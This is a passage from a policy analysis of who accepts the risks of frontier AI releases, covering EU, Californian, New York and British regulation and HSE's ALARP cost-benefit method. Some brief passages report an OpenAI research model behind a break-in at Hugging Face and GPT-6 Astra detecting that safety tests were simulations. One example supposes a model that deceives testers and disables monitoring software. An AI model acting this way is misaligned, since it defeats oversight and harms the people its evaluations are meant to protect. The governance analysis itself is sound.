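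| | Who judges the residual risk acceptable | Whether a person must sign | Whether an outsider can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, with an outside certifier for some products | Yes, to declare that the system complies | Certifiers can refuse some products, and national authorities can order unsafe systems off the market |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | The developer | No | The AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model but does not approve it first |
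| California's SB 53 | The developer | No | No |

### How far Europe requires providers to reduce a risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if its use could seriously affect people's safety or fundamental rights, such as software that sorts job applications. Article 9 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to reduce the system's risks until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who judges, but in practice it is usually the provider, which can check most high-risk systems itself. Only some products, such as many medical devices, need an outside certifier.

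Lawmakers disagreed about how far providers must reduce risk. The European Commission's 2021 draft required them to reduce it "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable because it did not let providers consider cost, so they could not tell when they had done enough. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which allowed providers to consider what was reasonable and to weigh costs against benefits. That approach is closer to the British standard of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

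Europe had already tried the stricter wording on medical devices. The industry's risk management standard treated "as far as possible" as roughly equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which let manufacturers consider cost. The Commission objected in 2010, and a later edition of the standard ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about where to stop reducing risk. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost calculations in a separate document. Manufacturers probably kept considering cost, but regulators were less likely to see that they did.

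The final Act requires providers to reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", but Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce through design, development or information for users. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 2% of qualified disabled applicants, and its maker could cut this to 1.9% for €10 million. Under the 2021 draft, the maker would have to pay. Under ALARP, it could decline if the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The improvement is technically feasible, so to avoid paying under the final text, the maker would have to argue that the remaining errors are not a risk it can reasonably reduce. A court may have to decide whether that argument works.

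Fraser and Bello y Villarino also argued that these judgements depend on values, so regulators and the people affected should help make them. A provider that checks its own system can still decide without consulting either.

The provider must draw up a declaration that the system complies with the EU AI Act, stating the name and function of the person who signed it. But that person signs on the company's behalf and doesn't take on a personal duty like the one Tony Gibson breached at Ports of Auckland. These rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until August 2028.

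### The European code for frontier models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and a frontier model does not count as a high-risk system merely because it is powerful. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can meet these duties.

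Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer defines measurable tiers for each risk in advance, based mainly on what a model can do. One tier might cover models that can help a person with basic training make a known biological weapon. The developer decides which safeguards a model at that tier would need and leaves a safety margin, because tests can miss things and safeguards can fail. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for example by adding safeguards or withholding the model, and then reassess the risks.

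This comes close to the formal risk acceptance that air forces and space agencies use, and it applies to more than just release. Its weakness is that the developer both writes and applies the criteria. A developer that sets a tier too high can follow the code and still run a risk that most outsiders would reject. To make this harder, the code requires the developer to send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must justify the decision to go ahead and explain how the company made it, including whether outsiders contributed.

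The code also divides responsibility for systemic risk into four functions:

- oversight, for example by a committee of the board;
- ownership, by executives who manage the risk;
- support and monitoring, for example by a chief risk officer;
- assurance, by internal or external auditors.

These functions separate the person who runs a project from the people who check it, as NASA does with its technical authorities. But the code does not give the risk officer or the auditors a veto, and it does not require the company to tell the public who approved a particular model.

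The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could face a €1.2 billion fine, a much stronger deterrent than Carlos Abarca's fine at TSB.

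The Office normally receives the developer's report at about the time the model goes on sale, so customers may use it for weeks or months before an evaluation is complete. The Act also excludes most research and testing before a model reaches the market. It probably would not have covered the OpenAI research model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

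### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Ziosi (2026) explains the reasoning behind it in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. AI changes so quickly that early rules may be the wrong ones, but waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 therefore lets developers choose their own precautions, because they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check and later legislators can use.

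SB 53 requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. It must also cover "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", which could describe either a named executive with the power to refuse a release or a committee that meets twice a year.

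Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But it can lawfully change the framework, even to raise a limit it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic made the kind of change the law allows when it replaced its commitment to pause with a judgement about benefits and risks.

New York's legislature initially went further. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, required large developers to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance", though it did not make those staff responsible for accepting the risk. It also banned the release of any model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", so a court could have ruled that a company should not have released a model even if the company had followed its own framework. Governor Kathy Hochul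 signed the bill in December 2025 in return for amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Such an audit might have exposed the gap between rule and practice that Gibson missed at the port. But an annual audit may come months after a release, and if it checks only whether the company followed its framework, the company still decides how much risk the framework allows.

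### California's suit and its new recommendations

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards, and that the attack was a foreseeable result. If the case goes to trial, a court will consider what the company should have known and what it could reasonably have done, which is roughly what the judges considered in *Edwards*.

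People can sue over decisions that no release procedure covers, such as OpenAI's decision to restart its tests after rebuilding the package service. The company also can't defend itself by citing official approval, as the employers in *Baker* did, because no official approved those tests. But a court acts only after something has gone wrong and may take years to reach a judgment, by which time OpenAI may have trained several new generations of models. And if an accident were bad enough, no court could make the company pay for all the harm.

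Two days later, California published recommendations for preventing such incidents. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state, not the companies, should set minimum safety standards. Independent testers would check developers throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need a verified way to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input.

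Under these proposals, developers would have to meet a minimum standard for risk set by the state. At present they can satisfy SB 53 by following their own frameworks, even lenient ones. California has already passed two laws that could support the testing. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. How well this works will depend heavily on who chooses and pays these organisations.

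A more basic difficulty with the shutdown power is that somebody has to recognise the emergency. OpenAI's engineers took about two months to recognise theirs, and the state knew less than they did. A shutdown order also can't reach copies of a model whose weights are already public. The power would be most useful when a model runs on the developer's own servers and the developer hesitates to stop it, despite plain danger, because stopping would be expensive.

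None of this is law yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation. Gavin Newsom, the outgoing governor, wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum.

Some members of Congress have proposed giving the federal government a say before advanced models are released. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called for an independent body that would license developers of the most advanced models. Their 2025 bill, which Congress has not passed, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. A less drastic option is to place government examiners inside AI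 companies, as American regulators already do at the largest banks. Examiners would see problems earlier than an annual auditor could, but they could only report them unless a law also let them stop the work.

### The British committee's answer

Britain has no law on the safety of frontier models. The government's AI Security Institute tests many of them, but only because the developers cooperate. *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the Institute has no guaranteed access to a model before release. If the Institute thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer can still release it.

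Of these documents, the committee's is the clearest about who should judge the risk. The committee wrote that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Researchers and companies would inform these decisions but not make them. In 1988, HSE similarly held that experts alone should not decide what level of risk from nuclear power is tolerable.

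The committee identified ten gaps in the British system. The first is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. It also found that Britain lacks independent checks on developers' safety claims, controls on training and internal deployment, safety evidence before release, and any power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights.

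These proposals depend on one another. If the government could halt a release but had no agreed level of acceptable risk, a minister would have to decide each case under pressure, with the developer warning about lost investment and campaigners warning about disaster. An agreed level would give the minister a standard to apply and help the developer plan. But without the power to stop a release, the government could do little more than advise the developer to meet that standard.

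The committee also recommends a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. The duty's effect would depend heavily on whether Parliament limited it to what is reasonably practicable, as it did in the Health and Safety at Work Act. Without that limit, a developer might be liable for almost any harm its model caused. This would compensate victims better but could lead some companies to withdraw from Britain. Either way, the duty would fall on the company, so Parliament would need a separate rule to make a named executive answerable.

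Another committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already recommended an AI Bill and a new regulator in September, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It was particularly concerned that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their models, even though those organisations are often less able to find and fix problems. The NHS hospital with an AI note-taker is in this position. The committee thought responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, which for a flaw in the model is usually the developer.

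### What the British government has said so far

British governments normally have two months to reply formally to a committee's report. Before this report appeared, ministers had avoided committing themselves. In a September letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The following month, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not specify where legislation was needed.

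The prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further when he gave evidence to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four principles on which he wants international agreement: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, and AI serves good purposes. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, but he did not announce any power to block a release.

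Byrne questioned Burnham at the same session. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) recounts that he welcomed the principles, which he said echoed his committee's report, but pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator had published. Burnham replied that people at the leading developers were worried about the pace of progress and had told him that governments needed to intervene. He also suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies, which OpenAI is already trying voluntarily.

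### The case against state approval

The most common objection to requiring a regulator's approval is that regulators are slow. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 after about two months. America's Food and Drug Administration aims to complete a standard review of a new drug in about ten months. At that speed, a regulator would still be studying a model after its developer had replaced it several times. Delay can also do harm, for example if hospitals and power companies have to wait for a model that would find flaws in their software.

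A review need not take that long. In December 2020 the FDA authorised Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine three weeks after the company applied, because FDA staff had followed its development from early on. An AI regulator with access to a model during training could similarly do most of its work before the developer applied for approval. It could also concentrate on models with dangerous new abilities and let minor updates through. The comparison is limited, though, because Pfizer had results from a trial with more than 40,000 participants, and no such trial can test whether a model will help cause a catastrophe.

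Regulators may also lack the expertise. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* notes that many British regulators lack resources, powers and technical knowledge of AI. Regulators in this position tend to rely on the company they are supposed to check. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. It approved the aircraft without fully understanding the flight control software that contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.

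Governments can build expertise if they pay for it. Narayan recalled that Britain's early laws on child labour in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed its first inspectors, only four for thousands of mills. The AI Security Institute already has more than a hundred technical experts and regularly tests frontier models. A regulator does not have to know as much as the developer, because it can require the developer to make the case for deployment and then look for weaknesses in it.

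But even the best-informed regulator can't measure the risk well yet. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the Institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. A regulator that insisted on proof might have to refuse every new model, while one that accepted the best available evidence might approve what the developer would have released anyway. Legislators would therefore have to decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, a decision that present laws mostly leave to the company.

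Another danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The House of Lords committee report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) warned that rival developers were each seeking rules that favoured them. Large companies may welcome an expensive approval process that keeps smaller competitors out. People also move between the two sides. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the Commons science committee complained in September 2026 that the chair of a public research funding agency intended to keep his post while lobbying for Anthropic. She called this a clear conflict of interest. Of the contributors to the Carnegie report on SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic, one has joined OpenAI, and one has joined the California agency that receives incident reports under the law.

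These job moves do not show that anyone gave biased advice. The field is small, and experts who know frontier models well have often worked for a developer or may do so later. Governments can require a waiting period between government and developer jobs and publish the reasons for each decision. Capture is also a weak argument for leaving things as they are, since a company that approves its own releases has a more direct interest in the outcome than a regulator who might later want a job there.

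Jurisdiction may be the hardest problem for Britain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside Britain's legal reach. If Britain refused to approve a model, people elsewhere could still use it to attack British computers. If the developer published the model's weights, people in Britain could download them.

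A country can still control what companies sell to its own people, which is how the AI Act applies to American developers. Losing the European market is a substantial threat, although a developer might release a model everywhere else first. California has a stronger position because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered there. No single government's approval will be enough for models that developers in other countries release openly, which is one reason Burnham is seeking an international agreement.

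Some critics worry more about how a government would use the power. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer chatbots that could influence public opinion. By the end of 2024 its regulator had registered 302 generative AI services, so approval on a large scale is possible. But the Chinese rules require the output to uphold "core socialist values". In a democracy, a law could restrict the regulator to a short list of physical dangers, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and let developers appeal to a court.

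Finally, official approval may make companies less careful. A developer might argue, like the employers in *Baker*, that meeting an official standard was enough. Britain's nuclear industry avoids this by keeping operators responsible for safety throughout, even though they need a licence and the regulator's consent to important steps. An AI law could do the same by requiring a developer to have both the regulator's approval and an executive willing to sign off the risk.

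## Whether the risk of a frontier model can be weighed against the cost of reducing it

Anyone who signs off a frontier model, whether an executive or a regulator, has to judge whether the developer has done enough to make it safe. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has a method for judging this at chemical plants and other dangerous sites, which compares the cost of a precaution with the value placed on preventing the deaths and injuries it would avert. The comparison requires an estimate of how likely an accident is. Engineers can usually produce that estimate for a chemical plant, but nobody can yet produce one for a catastrophe caused by an AI model, and the result of the comparison depends almost entirely on it.

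### How HSE weighs a precaution

*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), first sets limits on the risk to any one person. The limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who run a risk for the sake of wider society. HSE treats a risk above the limit as intolerable whatever its benefits, except in unusual circumstances, and a risk below about 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable. A risk between these levels is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

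HSE says these limits "rarely bite" because most British industries do much better, and a danger that puts individuals at such high risk usually alarms society for other reasons too. HSE therefore has a separate limit for accidents that could kill many people at once. It treats an accident at a major industrial site as intolerable if it could kill 50 or more people and its chance is above 1 in 5,000 per year. This figure came from studies of the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the studies, and ministers judged the risk there just tolerable after improvements.

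If a risk is within the limits, HSE next looks at good practice, such as official codes and recognised technical standards. It expects duty holders to follow good practice whatever a cost-benefit calculation shows. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, for example, the guard must be there however briefly the machine runs. HSE finds calculation more useful where good practice does not exist, is out of date or does not fit the case. Frontier AI fits both of the cases that HSE's detailed advice on ALARP was meant for, which HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* describes as unusual work without established good practice and sites where a disaster could happen.

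The calculation puts a price on each death prevented. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives a value of £2,264,000 for a fatal injury, in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of this is for the loss of life, and the rest is for financial costs such as lost output. HSE then multiplies the total benefit by a disproportion factor, a method also used in the Ministry of Defence's guidance for military aircraft.

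There is no formula for this factor. HSE's nuclear inspectors started from a factor of 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. For chemical plants and similar sites, HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* used at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks that were nearly acceptable, and at least 10 for risks at the limit of what is tolerable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that store large amounts of dangerous chemicals, acknowledged that the upper value of 10 was only a suggestion and that it was "still unclear" how the factor should rise with the risk.

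HSE's own example is a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The figures come from a draft of HSE's guidance, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), which the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association holds:

| Harm prevented | Number | Value of each | Value over 25 years |
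|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,250,000 | £6,250 |
| Major injuries | 40 | £140,000 | £1,400 |
| Minor injuries | 200 | £11,000 | £550 |
| Total | | | £8,200 |

HSE thought a factor above 10 unlikely, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £82,000 to remove the risk. The sum is this low, even with 20 lives at stake, because the explosion has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening during the plant's lifetime.

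HSE has since withdrawn both notes that gave factors for chemical sites, and it has been reviewing its general ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001. The pipeline industry still uses the method. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) recommends a factor of 10 and values a death at about £2.5 million, which is HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million adjusted for inflation.

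### The same calculation for a model that could kill everyone

Suppose a new AI model could, in the worst case, kill all 8 billion people alive. The table uses a value of £2 million per life, slightly below HSE's current figure, and a factor of 10. These inputs and the probabilities are illustrative.

| Chance that the release kills everyone | Expected deaths | Value of removing the risk | Spending that is not grossly disproportionate |
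|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | £160 trillion | Up to £1,600 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | £1.6 trillion | Up to £16 trillion |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | £16 billion | Up to £160 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | £16 million | Up to £160 million |

If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the developer might have to spend up to £16 trillion on safeguards, about five times what Britain's economy produces in a year. No company has that much, but the developer can remove the risk from its own release for far less by not releasing the model. Suppose the model would earn £50 billion in profit. If withholding it counts as a precaution, as grounding the Nimrod fleet did, the developer could release it only if the chance of catastrophe was below about 1 in 3 million. At 1 in a billion, the developer could release the model but might still have to spend £160 million on safeguards.

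If a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, each person's risk equals HSE's yearly limit for a member of the public, so one such release a year would be just tolerable by that measure. Yet the expected number of deaths is 800,000, which is 8 billion times the limit of 0.0001 expected casualties for an American rocket launch. Each person's risk can look small while the total is enormous, as with a rocket launch over a large population. At 1 in 10 million, HSE would call the risk to each person broadly acceptable, although the expected number of deaths would still be 800.

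The limit for accidents with many deaths is far stricter. For chemical sites, HSE extended it to larger accidents by assuming that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. At 8 billion deaths, the limit would be about 1 in 800 billion per year. The launch limit would be stricter still, at 1 in 80 trillion per release. Neither HSE nor the FAA intended its limit for accidents on this scale, and HSE warns that its limit applies directly only to major industrial sites. A developer could not show that a model met either limit.

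The price per life is also doubtful at this scale. HSE based its 2001 figure on the one the government used for new road schemes, where a safer junction might save a few lives. Multiplying that figure by 8 billion treats human extinction as a very large number of road deaths and leaves out everyone who would have been born later. HSE notes that people fear irreversible harm to future generations, and that nobody agrees how much extra weight to give that fear. If extinction were a thousand times worse than the sum of the individual deaths, the developer might have to spend £160 billion even if the chance of extinction were only 1 in a billion.

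### Why nobody can supply the probability

Engineers estimate accident frequencies like the one in HSE's example from the failure rates of valves, pipes and operators at many plants, because no chemical plant has run for 100,000 years. HSE accepts that these estimates may still be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A tenfold error would change the £82,000 to £8,200 or £820,000. By comparison, the probabilities in the table for the AI model differ by a factor of 10 million.

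HSE handles uncertain inputs by varying them and checking whether the conclusion changes. Its 2004 draft warned that some inputs might be uncertain by a factor of three or more. A duty holder who had not used the most cautious value could not rely on a cost that exceeded the limit by less than that factor. This precaution is sensible when the answer might be £50,000 or £150,000, but it cannot help much when the answer might be £160 million or £1,600 trillion.

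Frontier AI has no accident record that could narrow that range. There have been incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, but no catastrophe. One generation of models may also behave differently from the next. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* identifies the lack of historical data as a particular obstacle to estimating the risk that people lose control of an AI system.

Developers can run tests instead, but tests cannot easily rule out rare failures. If a model passes 30,000 independent tests without a failure, the developer can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 such tests. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion would take about 3 billion tests without a failure. A popular model may have that many conversations with users, so a fault too rare for the developer to find could still appear soon after release.

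This reasoning also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but GPT-6 Astra often appeared to detect that the AI Security Institute's tests were simulations. If a model behaves well because it has picked up signs of a test, running more tests of the same kind will not correct the error, so 3 billion clean results could be as misleading as 30,000.

Misuse is harder to predict than corrosion in a pipe, which proceeds in much the same way whatever alarm engineers install, because people who want to misuse a model may look for a way around each new safeguard. If one of them publishes a workaround, thousands of others can copy it the next day. The chance of harm therefore depends on the model, who is trying to misuse it, what other resources they have and how quickly the developer responds.

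A chemical company that cannot calculate a risk precisely can still follow established good practice, but AI developers have less of it to follow. Feakins and colleagues contrast frontier AI with fields where laws and industry standards already give engineers specific safety requirements. The European code of practice is a start, but it leaves each developer to decide which risks are acceptable, and nobody yet knows whether following it prevents disasters.

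### What current risk models can estimate

Researchers have made some progress with smaller harms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a method that Murray and colleagues developed in 2025. They divide a representative attack into steps and estimate how often people would attempt and complete each step without AI. They then use test results and other evidence to estimate how much AI changes those figures, and combine the estimates statistically. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

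Suppose a criminal group sends ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, to small firms. If it makes 100 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim £200,000, the expected loss is £1 million a year. With an AI model that saves time and writes more convincing emails, the group might make 200 attempts a year, of which 8% succeed. The model would raise the expected annual loss by £2.2 million, to £3.2 million, and a developer could compare that increase with the cost of a safeguard. These numbers are invented, but police and insurers have real ones for the period before AI.

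Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) estimate how much AI reduces the cost of the hardest steps in a cyberattack. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapt risk assessment methods from nuclear power and aerospace, working forwards from what a model can do and backwards from the harm it might cause.

These models are most useful where an ordinary version of the harm already exists. For a catastrophe that has never happened, researchers have to ask experts for the missing probabilities. Experts may disagree widely, and multiplying several of their guesses produces a figure that looks more precise than any of them. The steps may also depend on one another. For example, a model that deceives its testers may be better at disabling the software that monitors it. If analysts gave each of these steps a chance of 1 in 1,000 and treated them as independent, they would calculate a 1 in a million chance of both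 happening. But if the first almost always led to the second, the chance of both would be close to 1 in 1,000.

A signatory also needs to know the total risk, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers usually judge each risk separately. Ten unrelated dangers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, would together have a chance of about 1 in 1,000. A developer that approved each one as just tolerable would accept about ten times the risk it intended.

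### When the possible harm seems infinite

Feakins and colleagues write that if a release had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, its severity "would appear to be infinite". Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so every precaution would be worth its cost and no model could be released. If delay also had a tiny chance of leading to catastrophe, for example because a less careful rival released a model first, its expected harm would be infinite too, and the calculation could not justify either choice.

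They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because a risk owner may deploy a system once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This is only a partial answer, because gross disproportion is itself a comparison between cost and risk. If the harm is infinite, no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. ALARP avoids this only if the signatory gives the catastrophe a finite value, as the table does, and then the decision depends on the probability again.

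ALARP also applies only to tolerable risks. HSE does not allow a duty holder to justify an intolerable risk with a cost-benefit calculation. A developer that has adopted every affordable safeguard may therefore still have a model too risky to release.

ALARP is more helpful for directing attention to particular precautions. A signatory who has no idea whether the total risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion may still see that one safeguard is cheap and likely to help.

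### Thresholds instead of calculations

Other industries often compare a risk with a fixed threshold. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The regulator sets this limit, so an airline or manufacturer cannot choose a looser one.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung considered whether developers could do something similar. They wanted companies to state how much risk they would accept and use that figure to help choose capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. They advised basing actual decisions mainly on capability thresholds because risk estimates were not reliable enough. The newer models of cybercrime have made these estimates more reliable for some harms, but not for extinction.

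Most developers use capability thresholds, which are easier to apply because testers can check whether a model helps a novice complete a laboratory task and don't have to estimate how many novices want to make a weapon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* objects that such thresholds show that harm is possible but not how likely it is, and often leave out the circumstances in which people will use the model. For example, a model that gives dangerous help to 100 vetted scientists is much less of a threat than one that gives the same help to 100 million unvetted users.

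Some developers treat a model crossing a threshold as a reason to stop, while others add prescribed safeguards and continue. Few allow a margin for error in the tests. A signatory can easily check whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the promised safeguards are in place, but these checks show that the remaining risk is tolerable only if someone has justified the threshold itself.

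Another approach is to consider marginal risk, which is how much a release changes the risk compared with some baseline. If criminals can already get the same help from a freely available model, withholding a new one may prevent very little harm. This reasoning is reasonable and avoids having to estimate the total risk, but developers choose different baselines, including human experts, the world before the release, their own previous model and their competitors' models.

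Alaga and Chen (2025) warn that a moving baseline can produce a "boiling frog" effect, in which each increase in risk seems small and nobody notices the total. If every release is 10% riskier than the last, and each signatory accepts that as a minor change, the risk more than triples after 12 releases. If two companies each use the other's latest model as the baseline, both can keep raising the risk while truthfully reporting that their model is only slightly riskier than the other's.

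European railways avoid this by requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing one, so the risk cannot creep upwards. AI developers could adopt the same rule, or compare every model with the level of risk at a fixed date, such as the start of 2023. With a fixed baseline, a signatory could see how much risk the industry had added in total, but would still need another way to judge how much was too much.

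### Deciding without a number

British practice covers cases in which nobody can calculate the benefit of a precaution. For chemical and similar sites, HSE told its inspectors to apply the precautionary principle if two conditions were met. First, there had to be good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance was remote, based on evidence or a plausible account of how it would happen. Second, the science had to be too uncertain for a calculation to rule out the precaution with confidence. HSE then expected the duty holder to adopt measures that seemed reasonable at first sight. UKOPA still gives similar advice to pipeline operators.

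So the lack of a number does not excuse a developer from acting. The burden of proof leads to the same conclusion. A duty holder must take a precaution unless it can show that the precaution would be grossly disproportionate, which the National Coal Board failed to do in *Edwards*. A developer that has no idea how much risk a precaution would remove cannot show this unless the precaution is obviously extravagant or useless.

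HSE reduced the task to two questions in its guidance for chemical sites: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" If the risk was low enough, the operator could answer in words rather than numbers. The same questions would suit a meeting about a frontier model. For instance, if outside evaluators have asked for another month to examine signs of deception, the signatory should be able to explain why the evaluators are not getting it.

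Suppose that month would cost the developer £160 million. With the same illustrative inputs as before, the delay is worth its cost if it reduces the chance of everyone dying by at least one in a billion. Decision-makers only have to judge whether a month of testing is likely to achieve that reduction, which they can do without knowing whether the original chance was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. A reduction of that size seems plausible if the evaluators have found something worrying and the developer will act on what they learn.

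The cost may also be lower than the developer first claims. In the 2004 draft, HSE did not let an operator count postponed production as lost. Oil left in the ground during repairs can be sold later, so the operator could count only interest and some extra running costs. Likewise, a developer loses little if its customers buy the model a month later. It does lose revenue if some of them move permanently to a competitor, and a model's short commercial life makes that loss more likely.

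HSE also excluded costs to other people, such as inconvenience to customers who have to wait. But if a precaution created new risks for others, HSE subtracted these from its benefit. A developer could therefore argue that a delay would leave hospitals exposed to cyberattacks that the model might have helped to prevent. The argument that a reckless rival will release first would be weaker, because HSE counted transferred risks only as far as the duty holder controlled them. HSE wrote this for chemical sites, which do not face this kind of race, so a court or regulator might reasonably give more weight to the risk from a rival in AI.

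HSE's requirement for evidence or a plausible explanation limits which precautions such a low bar can justify. Without it, almost any precaution would pass, because nobody could prove that a measure fell short of one in a billion. A month in which nobody runs new tests or improves a safeguard has no clear benefit, so the developer need not wait. A successful argument for one month doesn't automatically justify a second, because the evaluators may have finished the most useful work.

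A staged release can provide some of the same information at lower cost. The developer might give the model to 1,000 vetted users, then to paying customers, and only later to everyone, checking for misuse at each stage. Climate planners use robust decision making to compare options across many possible futures without estimating how likely each one is. A staged release does fairly well in such a comparison. If the model is safe, the developer loses a few weeks of full sales, and if it is dangerous in a way that appears early, the developer may find out in time to withdraw it. A staged release does badly if the danger appears only when millions of people have access, or if the model behaves well until the last stage. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer expand access in stages or withdraw the model.

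These methods help a signatory choose between precautions, but they cannot show that the best available precautions are enough. HSE has decided that question without relying on a number. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, an industrial chemical that causes cancer, because exposure was very hard to control and the harm was severe. HSE says it will consider a ban where no reasonable control could be relied on to work in practice, or where society does not accept the risk even though experts think the controls are adequate. The Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, kept the ban on 2-naphthylamine after a public consultation supported its judgement.

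## Whether anyone can accept a risk on behalf of outsiders

Some risk remains however carefully a developer chooses its precautions, and most of the people exposed to it will never see the safety case. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a lifting bridge with a family in the back. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first. Häggström compares him with Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the eight billion people it might endanger.

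His complaint rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Only the people who bear a risk, or someone they have authorised, may accept it.
2. The public bears the risk of frontier AI.
3. The public has not authorised the executives of AI companies to accept that risk.

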